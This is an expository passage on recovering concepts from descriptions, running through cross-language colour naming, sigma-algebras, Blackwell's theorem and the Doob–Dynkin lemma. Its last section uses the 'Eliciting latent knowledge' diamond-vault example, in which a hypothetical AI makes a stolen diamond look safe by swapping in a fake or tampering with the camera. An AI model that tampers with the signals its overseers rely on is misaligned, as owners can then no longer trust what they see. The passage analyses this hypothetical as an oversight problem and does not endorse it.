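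Both groups could still tell the colours apart, picking the right square about 96% of the time. They also put the boundary in almost the same place, at 8.7 on the scale of 20 for Russian speakers and 8.6 for English speakers. So both groups can see the difference between siniy and goluboy colours, and the refinement test gives the same result for both. Winawer and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to habit, since Russian speakers have to make this distinction every time they name a blue. A partition does not record how often people make a distinction, so the refinement test cannot detect this habit.

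The speed advantage is now in doubt. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls, showing each pair of colours 40 times instead of the original four. They found no effect of the boundary in either group, nor in a second experiment with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. They attribute the original result to slower responses to dark blues, which appear in some of the "same side" trials, and say this delay grows in people who respond slowly overall. The Russian speakers in the 2007 study averaged 1,085 milliseconds, compared with 734 in the first new experiment.

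The replication wasn't exact. The first experiment used only 15 of the 20 colours, and most of its Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. For comparison, the second experiment included the boundary between goluboy and green, where the researchers expected an effect based on earlier work. The spread of response times did differ there, but the main statistical model showed no effect, so it is unclear how small an advantage the method could have detected. There was one difference between the languages in the first experiment, where Russian speakers switched between their two words for blue more abruptly than English speakers switched between "dark blue" and "light blue".

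### Berinmo words that cross English ones

Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour words. *Wor* centres near yellow but extends into colours that English speakers call green. *Nol* covers much of green, blue and blue-purple. Take four chips that English speakers would describe as yellow, yellowish green, mid-green and blue, and number them 1 to 4. The partitions are

English = {1 | 2,3 | 4} and Berinmo = {1,2 | 3,4}.

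Neither language's partition refines the other's. English "green" groups chips 2 and 3, which Berinmo separates, and Berinmo wor groups chips 1 and 2, which English separates. Someone who hears both words can identify the chip, because the join puts each chip in its own block. The meet has a single block, because wor links 1 to 2, "green" links 2 to 3 and nol links 3 to 4. So no distinction among these chips can be recovered both from the English word alone and from the Berinmo word alone.

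In *Color categories are not universal*, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) studied how Berinmo speakers name and remember colours. They used 160 chips, taking every second hue in the survey's array and leaving out the neutrals. Such studies usually test memory by showing a person a colour briefly and then asking them to pick it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers do better when the pair straddles green and blue, whereas Berinmo speakers do better across Berinmo boundaries but not across English ones. Roberson and colleagues found such effects only at boundaries that the speaker's own language marks.

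Two languages whose colour boundaries cross make a better experiment than two whose boundaries are nested. If some pairs of colours were easier for human eyes to tell apart, both groups of speakers should find them easier, so an advantage that moves to different pairs depending on the language is harder to attribute to the colours themselves. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (2025) compared English and Himba speakers and again found effects at each language's own boundaries.

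The Berinmo work was an attempt to repeat an earlier result. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch Heider studied the Dani, whose language has two colour words, and found that they remembered colours much as English speakers did (The New York Times, 1999). Heider also found that people remember the best examples of colours especially well. Roberson and colleagues did not find this advantage among Berinmo speakers once they had corrected for a bias in how participants responded.

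### Best examples

Speakers regard some reds as better examples of red than others, which a partition does not show. Whether this omission loses information depends on where best examples come from. Roberson and colleagues hold that a language's colour boundaries are set first and that the best example of a colour is just the centre of its block. If so, anyone who has the partition and the distances between colours can work out the best examples, so omitting them from the partition loses no information.

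Regier and colleagues argue for the reverse order. Across the survey's 110 languages, speakers' choices of best example cluster near English white, black, red, green, yellow and blue. The researchers measured how far each language's best examples lay from those in Berlin and Kay's earlier data, and did the same for the centres of its blocks. The best examples were closer on average, which would not happen if each best example were simply the centre of its block.

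Regier and colleagues then tried to rebuild the Berinmo partition from its best examples. Their computer model puts a bell-shaped distribution around each of the five best examples and gives every chip the word whose distribution is highest there. It named 90% of the chips correctly. They concede that a good fit may be unsurprising, because they had adjusted the widths of the five distributions to the same Berinmo data. With best examples taken from the whole survey instead of from Berinmo, the model named 84% correctly. The best examples may therefore largely determine the partition, but they cannot be recovered from it. Representing them requires a second function on the chips, such as how many speakers chose each chip as best.

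### Probabilities in place of words

*World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* also finds differences between speakers of the same language. It sorts the personal colour vocabularies of 2,367 speakers into three to six types, and speakers of one language can differ in type. The same types turn up in unrelated languages all over the world. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, say the assumption that colour words form hard partitions is false, because membership is graded and some regions of colour have no settled name.

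One reply is to keep the chips as the states but replace the word at each chip with the probability that a speaker uses it. Here are four chips with invented probabilities (*zelyony* is Russian for green).

| Chip | siniy | goluboy | zelyony | "blue" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Light blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turquoise | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
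| Green | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we keep only the most common word for each chip, the Russian partition refines the English one. When we include the probabilities, whether someone can recover the English concept from the Russian one depends on what they have been told.

Suppose someone knows all three Russian probabilities for a chip. The four chips have different Russian probabilities, so these identify the chip and therefore its English probabilities. The Russian partition thus refines the English one, but this test is too easy to pass. If a vocabulary's probabilities differ even slightly between any two chips, each chip is its own block and every concept on the chips is recoverable.

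Suppose a listener hears only the Russian word for a chip and has to reply in English, so that at each chip the replies have the same probabilities as an English speaker's. The listener may choose at random between replies. To match English speakers on the dark and light blue chips, the listener must always answer "blue" to siniy and goluboy, and to match them on the green chip, must always answer "green" to zelyony. The listener will then say "blue" for the turquoise chip 60% of the time, but English speakers say it 70% of the time, so no rule for replying matches English speakers on every chip.

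In symbols, this version requires probabilities r(v | w) of answering v to the word w such that, at every chip c,

q_E(v | c) = Σ_w r(v | w) q_R(w | c),

where q_R and q_E are the Russian and English naming probabilities and the sum runs over the Russian words. When every naming probability is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary refinement test, and r does the work of g. With graded words, it also shows how close a failure is. Here the rule misses by ten percentage points at one chip.

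The probability that speakers use a word for each colour still does not determine which colours are its best examples. English speakers in the table always call both dark blue and light blue "blue", though they might consider one a much better example of blue than the other.

### Speakers and occasions as part of the state

The other reply keeps exact partitions but enlarges Ω. Each state is now a chip named by a particular speaker on a particular occasion, and each state has one word.

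In the second experiment by Martinovic and colleagues, Russian speakers sorted blues, numbered from dark to light, against a white and a grey background. They were equally likely to say siniy or goluboy at 11.54 on white and at 10.38 on grey, so colour 11 was usually siniy on white and usually goluboy on grey. If we take the usual answer as the word, the states (11, white) and (11, grey) have the same colour but different words. By the theorem, the word cannot be recovered from the colour alone, though it can be recovered from colour and background together.

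The choice of word also depends on what the speaker has recently seen, so a full state would have to include that as well as the background. When the researchers showed the darker blues more often, the boundary on white moved to 10.88, and colour 11 became goluboy there too. The boundary between goluboy and green shifted with the background but not with such changes in frequency, so some boundaries depend on less context than others.

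To compare two languages, a state must contain a speaker of each. Suppose that, in the proportions given in the table, three of five Russian speakers call the turquoise chip goluboy and two call it zelyony, while seven of ten English speakers call it blue and three call it green. There are 50 ways to pair a Russian speaker with an English speaker. The rule that translates goluboy as "blue" and zelyony as "green" fails for the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs with goluboy and "green" and the 2 × 7 = 14 pairs with zelyony and "blue", which gives 23 exceptions out of 50.

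The two replies can differ on whether refinement holds. If six of the ten English speakers said "blue", the proportions would match and the probabilistic test would succeed, but 24 of the 50 pairs would still be exceptions. If five bilingual speakers each said "blue" exactly when they said goluboy, there would be no exceptions.

Enlarging Ω to include enough detail about the speaker and the occasion always makes the words a partition again, because each outcome then determines which word is used. Since this always works, it is not evidence that people name colours by a simple rule.

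### Colour naming as compression

Zaslavsky and colleagues take the first approach and ask why languages have the graded words they do. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener infers the colour from the word. Because perception is imprecise, the intended meaning M of a chip is a distribution over similar colours. The complexity of a vocabulary is the number of bits the word W carries about M, written I(M;W), and its accuracy is the number of bits W carries about the colour U, written I(W;U).

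The invented English words above show how grading lowers complexity. If the four chips are equally likely, the word carries 0.81 bits of information about the chip when speakers always call turquoise "blue", and 0.69 bits when they do so 70% of the time.

An efficient vocabulary minimises I(M;W) − β I(W;U), where β sets how much accuracy counts relative to complexity. A single word for all colours has zero complexity but gives the listener no information. At any finite β large enough to justify several words, the best probability of using each word changes gradually from colour to colour, so efficient compression predicts soft boundaries.

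Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this prediction with the World Color Survey and with English. The languages came close to the theoretical limit, with an average β of about 1.03. As a check, the researchers made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its words around the hues, and 93% of the languages were more efficient than all of their variants.

They also tested an adapted version of an earlier model by Regier, Charles Kemp and Kay, which predicts hard partitions. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match, the compression model scored 0.31 and the earlier model 0.32 at predicting mode maps, but they scored 0.18 and 0.47 on the full naming probabilities. Mode maps, which keep only the most common word for each chip, had hidden nearly all of the difference between the models. They can also hide a whole word, as in Culina, one of the surveyed languages, where a green category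 appears in the probabilities but not in the mode map because other words are more common at every chip.

As β rises, the model's categories split in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. Each new word starts as a minority choice and gradually becomes more common, so at some values of β, some colours have no settled name. The model's main error is to predict an early word for yellow, which the simplest vocabularies in the survey lack. A later paper, *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), attributes the efficiency of colour naming to repeated learning from one generation to the next, combined with the need to communicate.

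### Colour names in AI models

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the classic naming method to AI models that take in images and produce text, without restricting which colour names they can use. One experiment compared four sizes of InternVL model, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All four had the same visual encoder, which turns an image into numbers, but different language models. They used common colour words at different rates and differed in which of the rarer words they used most.

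In the refinement test, F is the encoder's output and C is the colour name. C varied, but the encoder that produces F stayed the same. If one of these models never outputs "turquoise", that is not evidence that its encoder fails to distinguish turquoise from blue.

In other networks, the vocabulary may also affect F. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* simulates Russian and English speakers and compares how much the network's internal responses differ from shade to shade. For blues, the average difference was 11.93 in the Russian version and 7.92 in the English one. For greens, which both languages cover with one basic word, it was 7.08 and 7.05.

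## A point on a line: why continuous descriptions need sigma-algebras

The 330 colour chips are a finite sample of a continuous range, and many instruments can show any number on a scale. The recoverability theorem still holds for such readings, because its proof does not depend on the number of states, but probability is harder to combine with partitions when the states form a continuum.

Suppose a point ω lands at random on the line from 0 to 1, with the probability of landing in any interval equal to the interval's length. The exact gauge, X, shows the point's position. The half gauge, H, shows "left" if ω is below 1/2 and "right" otherwise. The partition of X has a separate block for every point, so it refines the partition of H, which is {[0,1/2), [1/2,1]}. Anyone who reads X therefore knows which half the point is in. Yet under one natural way of translating partitions into probability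 theory, this no longer holds, and economists have disagreed since 2004 about what the failure means.

### Events

For a die, we can find the probability of a set of faces by adding up the probabilities of its members. This doesn't work on the line, because each point has probability zero. Probability theory therefore assigns probabilities directly to sets of states, called events. When countably many events don't overlap, meaning that we could number them first, second, third and so on, the probability of their union must equal the sum of their probabilities. If this rule also applied to uncountable collections, the whole line would have probability zero.

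Some sets cannot be events. Giuseppe Vitali found the standard example in 1905. Suppose the ends of the line are joined to make a circle, and two points belong to the same group when the distance between them is a rational number. Let V contain exactly one point from each group. Shifting V around the circle by each rational number from 0 up to but not including 1 gives countably many copies that do not overlap and together cover the circle. Since shifting a set does not change its length, all the copies must have the same probability. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but the sum is zero if each probability is zero and infinite if each is positive. V therefore cannot have a probability.

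A sigma-algebra is a family of sets of states that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. On the line, the usual choice is the Borel sets, the smallest sigma-algebra containing every interval, and V is not one of them.

A sigma-algebra can also represent what someone knows, if its members are the events that person can tell have happened or not. Someone who can tell whether E happened can also tell whether it didn't, which corresponds to closure under complements. *Information in Games and Decision-Making* (2007), a page of research notes, describes the usual view in economics that a person with a larger sigma-algebra knows more.

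### Where partitions and sigma-algebras agree

Let B(F) be the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the blocks of F. If F and C have countably many blocks, then F refines C exactly when B(F) contains B(C).

To prove this, we first show that B(F) consists of all unions of blocks of F. These unions form a sigma-algebra, because the complement of a union of blocks is the union of the other blocks. Any sigma-algebra containing the blocks also contains all their unions, because there are only countably many blocks.

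Now suppose F refines C. Each block of C is a union of blocks of F, so B(F) contains it, and therefore contains all of B(C). Conversely, suppose B(F) contains B(C). Then each block of C is a union of blocks of F, so no block of F lies partly inside a block of C and partly outside it. ∎

The machine that read a die as "low", "middle" or "high" divided the rolls into three blocks, so its sigma-algebra has 2³ = 8 events. Each event contains the rolls that get a "yes" under one of the eight yes-or-no concepts that can be recovered from the machine's reading.

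### The missing half

The exact gauge has uncountably many blocks, each a single point. B(X) consists of the countable sets and the sets with countable complements. It has to contain every countable set, since each is a countable union of points, and so it also has to contain their complements. These sets already form a sigma-algebra, because a countable union of countable sets is countable, and a union that includes a set with a countable complement also has a countable complement.

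The interval [0,1/2) and its complement are both uncountable, so B(X) does not contain the interval, although B(H) does. X refines H, but neither sigma-algebra contains the other. Gottwald and Braun use this example from Patrick Billingsley's textbook *Probability and Measure* to show that the equivalence for countable partitions does not extend to continuous readings.

Dubra and Echenique (2004), in *Information is not about measurability*, gave an example in which a decision maker whose information is a sigma-algebra prefers less information to more. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent names a half and wins £1 if the point is there. If the agent's information is a sigma-algebra, the agent can follow a plan only if the sigma-algebra contains the set of states in which the plan is to say "left". With B(H), the agent can name the correct half and win every time. With B(X), that set must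 be countable or have a countable complement, so its probability is 0 or 1. The agent is then almost certain to give the same answer wherever the point lands, and expects to win 50p. On this calculation, the agent should pay up to 50p to swap the exact gauge for the half gauge.

### Blackwell's theorem

That conclusion conflicts with a theorem David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) describes Blackwell's ranking, in which one source of information is more valuable than another if an agent prefers it whatever its prior probabilities and the decision it faces. For finite partitions, F ranks at least as high as C exactly when F refines C.

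Suppose first that F refines C, so that C = g(F). An agent who reads F can work out C and then do whatever they would have done on reading C, so F is at least as good. Now suppose F does not refine C. Then two states share a value of F but differ in C. Let each have probability 1/2, and let the agent bet on which is the true one. Someone who reads C always wins, but someone who reads F wins only half the time. ∎

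Blackwell's full theorem also covers noisy signals. One signal is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when some rule, which may choose its replies at random, turns the first into the second. The Russian colour word failed this condition against the English one at the turquoise chip, so the English word must be more useful for some decision.

Suppose the four chips in that table are equally likely, and a bet pays £10 if the chip is turquoise, costs £6 if it is light blue and £4 if it is green, and pays nothing if it is dark blue. A listener who hears *goluboy* would break even on average, since 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0, and so would one who hears *zelyony*, since 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0. The Russian word therefore never makes the bet profitable. A listener who hears the English word should accept on "blue", because 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1, and decline on "green", because 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1.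 Since each colour comes up one time in four, this earns 25p per chip on average.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that agents maximise expected utility and know how their signals arise (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025, *Value of Partial Information*). The agent with the two gauges satisfies both assumptions, so the fault must lie in the use of B(X).

### Generating the sigma-algebra from the reading

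The exact gauge shows a number, and a person who sees a number can tell whether it is below 1/2. To include such knowledge, we start from sets of readings instead of single blocks. Let F take values in a set Y that has its own sigma-algebra. For numbers, this is the family of Borel sets. The sigma-algebra generated by F, written σ(F), consists of the events

F⁻¹(A) = {ω : F(ω) is in A}, for every A in the sigma-algebra of Y.

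C is measurable with respect to F when σ(F) contains every event that C defines, that is, when σ(F) contains σ(C).

For the exact gauge, σ(X) is the family of all Borel sets in [0,1]. It contains [0,1/2), so the agent can win £1 with either gauge and has no reason to pay for a swap. Gottwald and Braun prove more generally that, for any loss function, moving from a coarser partition to a finer one never raises the lowest achievable average loss. The larger sigma-algebra allows every plan that the smaller one allowed.

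### The Doob–Dynkin lemma

Let F be a function from Ω to a space Y with a sigma-algebra, and let C be a real-valued function on Ω. By the Doob–Dynkin lemma, C is measurable with respect to F exactly when it can be recovered from F by a measurable function, meaning that some measurable g from Y to the real numbers satisfies C(ω) = g(F(ω)) at every state ω. The function g is measurable if, for every Borel set B, the set of readings that g sends into B belongs to the sigma-algebra of Y.

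One direction is short. If C = g(F), then the event "C is in A" is the same as the event "F is in g⁻¹(A)", which belongs to σ(F).

For the other direction, suppose that C is measurable with respect to F. We build g in stages.

1. Suppose C takes only countably many values c₁, c₂, and so on. The event "C = cₖ" belongs to σ(F), so it equals F⁻¹(Aₖ) for some measurable set of readings Aₖ. Two of these sets can overlap only at readings that never occur, so we remove from each set whatever belongs to an earlier one. We then define g to be cₖ on what is left of Aₖ, and 0 at any reading outside all the sets.
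2. Suppose C is never negative. For each n, let Cₙ be C rounded down to a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, or n if that is smaller. Each Cₙ has finitely many values and is measurable with respect to F, so stage 1 gives a function gₙ with Cₙ = gₙ(F). The functions Cₙ rise towards C. At each reading we let g be the least upper bound of the values of the gₙ, or 0 if they have no upper bound. Then g is measurable and C = g(F).
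3. Any other C is the difference of two functions that are never negative, namely its positive part and its negative part. Stage 2 applies to each. ∎

Suppose a third gauge shows the point's distance from the middle, F(ω) = |ω − 1/2|. Every event in σ(F) is symmetric about 1/2, because ω and 1 − ω give the same reading. The concept C(ω) = ω(1 − ω) is measurable with respect to F, because C = g(F) with g(y) = 1/4 − y². At ω = 0.3, C is 0.21, and rounding it down to eighths, sixteenths and sixty-fourths gives 0.125, 0.1875 and about 0.203, which approach 0.21 as the proof requires. The concept "left half" is not measurable with respect to F, because [0,1/2) is not symmetric about 1/2.

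Taraldsen (2018) proves several versions of the lemma under different assumptions in *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma*. The values of C need not be numbers. *On Skorohod spaces as universal sample path spaces* states the lemma for any C whose values lie in a standard Borel space. This is a space whose sigma-algebra consists of the Borel sets for some complete and separable way of measuring distance (*Some Notes on Standard Borel and Related Spaces*, 2008). Complete means that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together has a limit in the space, and separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Examples are the real line, ℝⁿ, and any countable set with all its subsets as events.

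The space where C takes its values needs enough events to distinguish those values. Taraldsen considers a space whose only events are the empty set and the whole space. Every function into that space is measurable with respect to every F, even a constant F. If C takes two values, no function g can recover C from a constant F.

As before, g is unique on the readings that occur, but we can no longer choose its other values freely. The set of readings that occur may not be measurable, so a g that is measurable on that set may no longer be measurable if we set it to 0 elsewhere. If C takes values in a standard Borel space, a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski guarantees that g has a measurable extension.

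The lemma is also useful for concepts that F does not determine. Suppose someone reads the half gauge and guesses the exact position. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 1/4 on "left" and 3/4 on "right", which reduces the average squared error from 1/12 to 1/48. This best guess is the conditional expectation of the position. In 1933 Kolmogorov defined it directly as a function of the reading. Taraldsen explains that Doob and other later writers defined it relative to a sigma-algebra, and so needed the lemma to turn it back into a function of the reading.

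### When checking pairs is enough

In the finite case, we needed to check only pairs of states. To use the Doob–Dynkin lemma, we have to check events, which is usually harder. Whether pairs are enough depends on whether a countable list of yes-or-no questions generates the whole sigma-algebra.

A sigma-algebra is countably generated if it is the smallest one containing some countable list of events. If F is real-valued, σ(F) is always countably generated, by the events "F is less than q" for rational numbers q. B(X) is not. Suppose a countable list of events generated it. Each event on the list is countable or has a countable complement, and we can replace those of the second kind by their complements. The union of the list is then a countable set, and no event on the list separates any two points outside it. No event in B(X) could separate them either. But B(X) contains every single point,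 so it separates all of them. ∎

So no gauge that shows a real number has B(X) as its sigma-algebra. *Random Variables with Measurability Constraints with Application to Opportunistic Scheduling* (2022) cites the existence of such sigma-algebras as a difficulty in applying the Doob–Dynkin lemma.

Partitions have a matching condition. A partition is measurable if there is a countable list of events, each a union of blocks, such that for any two blocks some event on the list contains one but not the other. For the exact gauge, the intervals with rational endpoints form such a list. Any such list E₁, E₂, ... also gives a real-valued function with the same blocks. Lubin uses the sum

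f(ω) = Σ 3⁻ⁿ 1ₙ(ω),

where 1ₙ(ω) is 1 if ω is in Eₙ and 0 otherwise. The digits of f(ω) in base 3 are the answers to the questions on the list. Base 2 would not work, since 0.0111... and 0.1000... are the same number in base 2 but stand for different answers.

The join and meet also carry over to measurable partitions. According to Gottwald and Braun, the join's sigma-algebra is the smallest one containing the sigma-algebras of both partitions, and the meet's sigma-algebra consists of the events that both sigma-algebras share, ignoring differences of probability zero.

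Vitali's groups form a partition that is not measurable. Let E be an event made up of whole groups. Shifting E around the circle by 1/n leaves it unchanged, so E takes up the same share of each of the n arcs of length 1/n, and that share is P(E). E is therefore independent of every arc with rational endpoints, and hence of every Borel set, including E itself. This gives P(E) = P(E)², so P(E) is 0 or 1.

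Now suppose a countable list of such events separated the groups. For each event on the list, either the event or its complement has probability 1. The overlap of these sets of probability 1 also has probability 1, and no event on the list separates any two points in it, so it must lie inside a single group. But each group is countable and has probability 0. ∎

In 1956 Blackwell studied spaces on which countably generated sigma-algebras and partitions match. Two states are in the same block of a sigma-algebra when none of its events separates them. A space is now called strongly Blackwell if its sigma-algebra is countably generated and contains every one-point set, and if any two countably generated sigma-algebras inside it with the same blocks are identical. Every standard Borel space is strongly Blackwell.

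On such a space, checking pairs is enough. Let F and C be measurable real-valued functions on Ω, and suppose F refines C. The pair (F, C) then has the same blocks as F, because adding C to F makes no new distinctions. The sigma-algebras σ(F, C) and σ(F) are both countably generated, so by Blackwell's condition they are identical. Therefore σ(F) contains σ(C), and the Doob–Dynkin lemma provides a measurable g. ∎

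*Some Notes on Standard Borel and Related Spaces* gives a special case: if a measurable function matches the points of two standard Borel spaces one to one, its inverse is also measurable.

Without Blackwell's condition, g can exist without being measurable. Suppose we enlarge the Borel sets on the circle just enough to make V an event. Let F(ω) = ω, and let C be the answer to "is ω in V?". Both are measurable functions on Ω. F separates every pair of states, so exactly one function g recovers C from F, and it checks whether a number is in V. But the events for the readings of F are the Borel sets, and V is not one of them, so g is not measurable. The Borel sets and the enlarged family are different, yet both are countably generated and have the same blocks, which Blackwell's condition forbids.

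Nobody is likely to come across such a g by accident. Tóbiás (2023), in *Cognitive limits and preferences for information*, notes that non-Borel sets are notoriously hard to exhibit. Constructing V, for example, requires choosing one element from each of uncountably many groups, with no rule for making the choice.

### The dispute over sigma-algebras as information

Dubra and Echenique concluded that a sigma-algebra is an inadequate model of what a signal reveals. Someone who reads the exact gauge can tell whether any given set of points contains ω, so Dubra and Echenique argue that a model of knowledge should be closed under all unions, not just countable ones. They also point out that different sigma-algebras can have the same partition. For example, the blocks are single points for both the Borel sets and B(X).

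Carlos Hervés-Beloso and Paulo Monteiro defended sigma-algebras in 2013. Given a partition, they call every union of its blocks, countable or not, an "informed set". The informed sets form a sigma-algebra, and refining the partition never removes any of them. To go the other way, they take the blocks of the sigma-algebra if it is countably generated. If it isn't, they first replace it with a countably generated one that differs from it only by sets of probability zero. For B(X), the replacement contains only the empty set and the whole line, so on their account B(X) carries no information.

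Lee objected in 2018 that the two procedures rest on different ideas of information. The informed sets of the exact gauge do not depend on probabilities, and they include V, to which no probability applies. But the procedure for going back to a partition ignores sets of probability zero. Lee therefore separates knowledge, which cannot be false, from belief, which requires only probability 1. For knowledge, Lee counts only informed sets that are also events, and shows that measurable partitions then correspond one to one with countably generated sigma-algebras. For belief, Lee adds to a sigma-algebra every event that the agent's updated probabilities make certain or impossible in each state. Lee concludes that B(X) carries full information about the point, the opposite of Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's answer.

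The disagreement over B(X) comes from two conflicting requirements on updated probabilities. Lee requires the agent to be certain of any event in its sigma-algebra that happens. B(X) contains every single point, so the agent must be certain of the exact position, and must give the left half probability 1 when the point is there and 0 when it isn't. But the usual definition, which Lee also adopts, requires the updated probability to be measurable with respect to B(X). This probability is not measurable, because B(X) does not contain [0,1/2). If we keep measurability, the updated probability of the left half is 1/2 almost everywhere, and the agent has learned nothing about it. Lee's answer for B(X) therefore does not follow from Lee's definitions, although the result about knowledge is unaffected. Tóbiás mentions a proposal to replace the measurability requirement with one stated in terms of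 partitions, which would allow the agent to be certain of the position.

Tóbiás's own approach, first published in 2021, separates what an agent observes from what the agent can understand. The observation is a partition, and a fixed sigma-algebra M contains the events the agent can understand. The agent knows the events in M that are unions of blocks of the partition. If M is the family of Borel sets, the exact gauge provides all of them, as σ(X) does. If M is B(X), neither the exact gauge nor the half gauge helps with the bet, because the agent cannot understand the event [0,1/2). For a given M, a finer partition is never worse. The calculation that produced the paradox assumed that the agent could understand [0,1/2) when reading the half gauge but not when reading the exact one.

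In the 2023 paper, Tóbiás proves that a person who understands only events that almost always or almost never happen places no value on any information source, and suggests that limits like this may help explain why few people own shares. Tóbiás's separation seems the clearest account of the example because it explains the apparent preference for less information while keeping both sigma-algebras and Blackwell's theorem. We can still use σ(F) to recover a concept from a real-valued description F without settling the dispute, because B(X) is not the sigma-algebra of any such description.

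### Real-valued activations

A layer of n artificial neurons produces n numbers, so its activations are a function F from inputs to ℝⁿ. *Latent Process Generator Matching* (2026), a machine-learning paper, states the Doob–Dynkin lemma for a countable family of real-valued functions, which covers any number of neurons in any number of layers. By this lemma, a real-valued concept is measurable with respect to the family exactly when it is a Borel function of the list of the functions' values.

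For a language model, Ω is usually countable, because each input is a finite string of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary. Only countably many lists of activations can occur, and every countable set in ℝⁿ is a Borel set. Any function on those lists therefore extends to a measurable function on ℝⁿ if we set it to 0 elsewhere, so checking pairs of inputs is enough. For an image network, we can treat the brightness of each pixel as a real number. Ω is then a standard Borel space, so checking pairs is again enough for any measurable concept if F is measurable, as it is for networks built from continuous functions.

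But even when g is measurable, a tiny change in x can change its output. Suppose an activation x can take any value in [0, 1), and let C be its twentieth binary digit. C is recoverable from x, and g is Borel, since the numbers with a 1 in that place form a finite union of intervals. Yet adding 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, to x always changes C. A standard 16-bit number format has only eleven significant binary digits, so for x above 1/2 that format cannot store C. Lubin's sum is a more extreme case, because a single activation of unlimited precision could hold the answers to infinitely many questions.

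Taraldsen also proves a version of the lemma that rules this out, with open sets in place of events. If C is continuous with respect to F, this version gives a g that is continuous on the readings that occur. For a yes-or-no concept, the condition means that every list of activations that occurs has some margin around it within which all inputs have the same answer. The twentieth digit fails this condition wherever it changes.

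Many networks contain neurons that output 0 whenever their input is negative. Let ω again be a point on the line from 0 to 1, and suppose one such neuron computes F(ω) = max(0, ω − 1/2). The activation is 0 at every point up to and including 1/2. The answer to "Is ω above 3/4?" is recoverable, because it is yes exactly when the activation is above 1/4. The answer to "Is ω below 1/4?" is not recoverable, because it differs for 0.1 and 0.4, which both give 0. The half gauge's reading is not recoverable either, but only because the point 1/2 counts as "right" and has the same activation as the left half. If g outputs "left" at 0 and "right" at every positive activation, it is wrong only at that point, which has probability zero.

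## A camera that matches the truth only in the training data

A readout of the neuron's activation gave the half gauge's reading at every point but one, and that point has probability zero. The mistake can still matter, because a state that has probability zero in the data from which we choose a readout can occur when we use that readout.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system operates a vault full of locks and other machinery in ways too complicated for its owner to follow, so the owner judges the results through a camera. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others only make it look safe, for example by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera.

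Let C be whether the diamond is present, and let F be whether the camera shows it. The table lists the four states with invented probabilities under P, the distribution of the training data, and Q, the distribution once the system is in use.

| State | Diamond | Camera | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | present | shows it | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tampered | absent | shows it | 0 | 0.2 |
| Open theft | absent | does not show it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
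| Blocked view | present | does not show it | 0 | 0 |

F groups the safe state with the tampered one, so it does not refine C, and no readout of the picture is right in all four states. Under P, though, only the safe state and the open theft occur, so the obvious readout ("present" if the camera shows the diamond, "absent" if it doesn't) is right with probability 1. Under Q the same readout is wrong 20% of the time, and when the camera shows a diamond, the real one is missing with probability 2/9.

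### Refinement up to probability zero

F refines C almost surely under P if F refines C on the states that remain after we remove some set N of states with P(N) = 0. In the table, N contains the tampered state and the blocked view.

If F has countably many values, this means that C = g(F) with probability 1 for some function g. Given N, the recoverability theorem gives us a g for which C = g(F) at every state outside N. Given g, we can let N be the set of states where C ≠ g(F).

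Rokhlin (1967), in *Lectures on the Entropy Theory of Measure-Preserving Transformations*, orders partitions in this way. If we also ignore differences of probability zero between events, measurable partitions correspond one to one with sigma-algebras on a large class of probability spaces, including the interval from 0 to 1. The sigma-algebra B(X) from the dispute over the exact gauge then corresponds to the partition with one block, which agrees with Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's view that B(X) carries no information.

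Plain refinement depends only on F and C. Almost-sure refinement also depends on the distribution P, so a claim that F recovers C almost surely is incomplete unless we specify P.

### Zero conditional entropy

Let C and F each have countably many values, and write p(c | y) for the probability that C = c given the reading F = y. The uncertainty that this reading leaves about C is

H(C | F = y) = −Σ_c p(c | y) log₂ p(c | y),

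where 0 log 0 counts as 0. The conditional entropy H(C | F) is the average of this quantity over the readings, weighted by their probabilities. F refines C almost surely exactly when H(C | F) = 0.

To prove this, note that −p log₂ p is never negative and is zero only when p is 0 or 1. So if H(C | F) = 0, then for every reading y of positive probability, each p(c | y) is 0 or 1. They add up to 1, so exactly one value of C has probability 1 given y. We let g(y) be that value, and choose g freely at readings of probability zero. Then C = g(F) with probability 1. Conversely, if C = g(F) with probability 1, then every reading y of positive probability gives the value g(y) probability 1 and all other values probability 0. Every term in the average is then zero. ∎

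For a continuous F, an integral replaces the average over readings, and the same argument applies to almost every reading.

In the table, the uncertainty about the diamond before anyone looks is 0.47 bits under P, and the camera removes all of it. Under Q it is 0.88 bits, and the camera leaves 0.69.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the same condition to define when an agent is in a position to know a hidden variable. Given any set of observations with positive probability, one value of the variable must have probability 1. They prove that this is equivalent to the weaker-sounding condition that the observations always single out one most likely value and that this value is almost surely correct.

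### Carrying recovery over to another distribution

Suppose C = g(F) with probability 1 under P, and every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then C = g(F) with probability 1 under Q.

The proof takes one line. Let E be the event that C ≠ g(F). Then P(E) = 0, so Q(E) = 0. ∎

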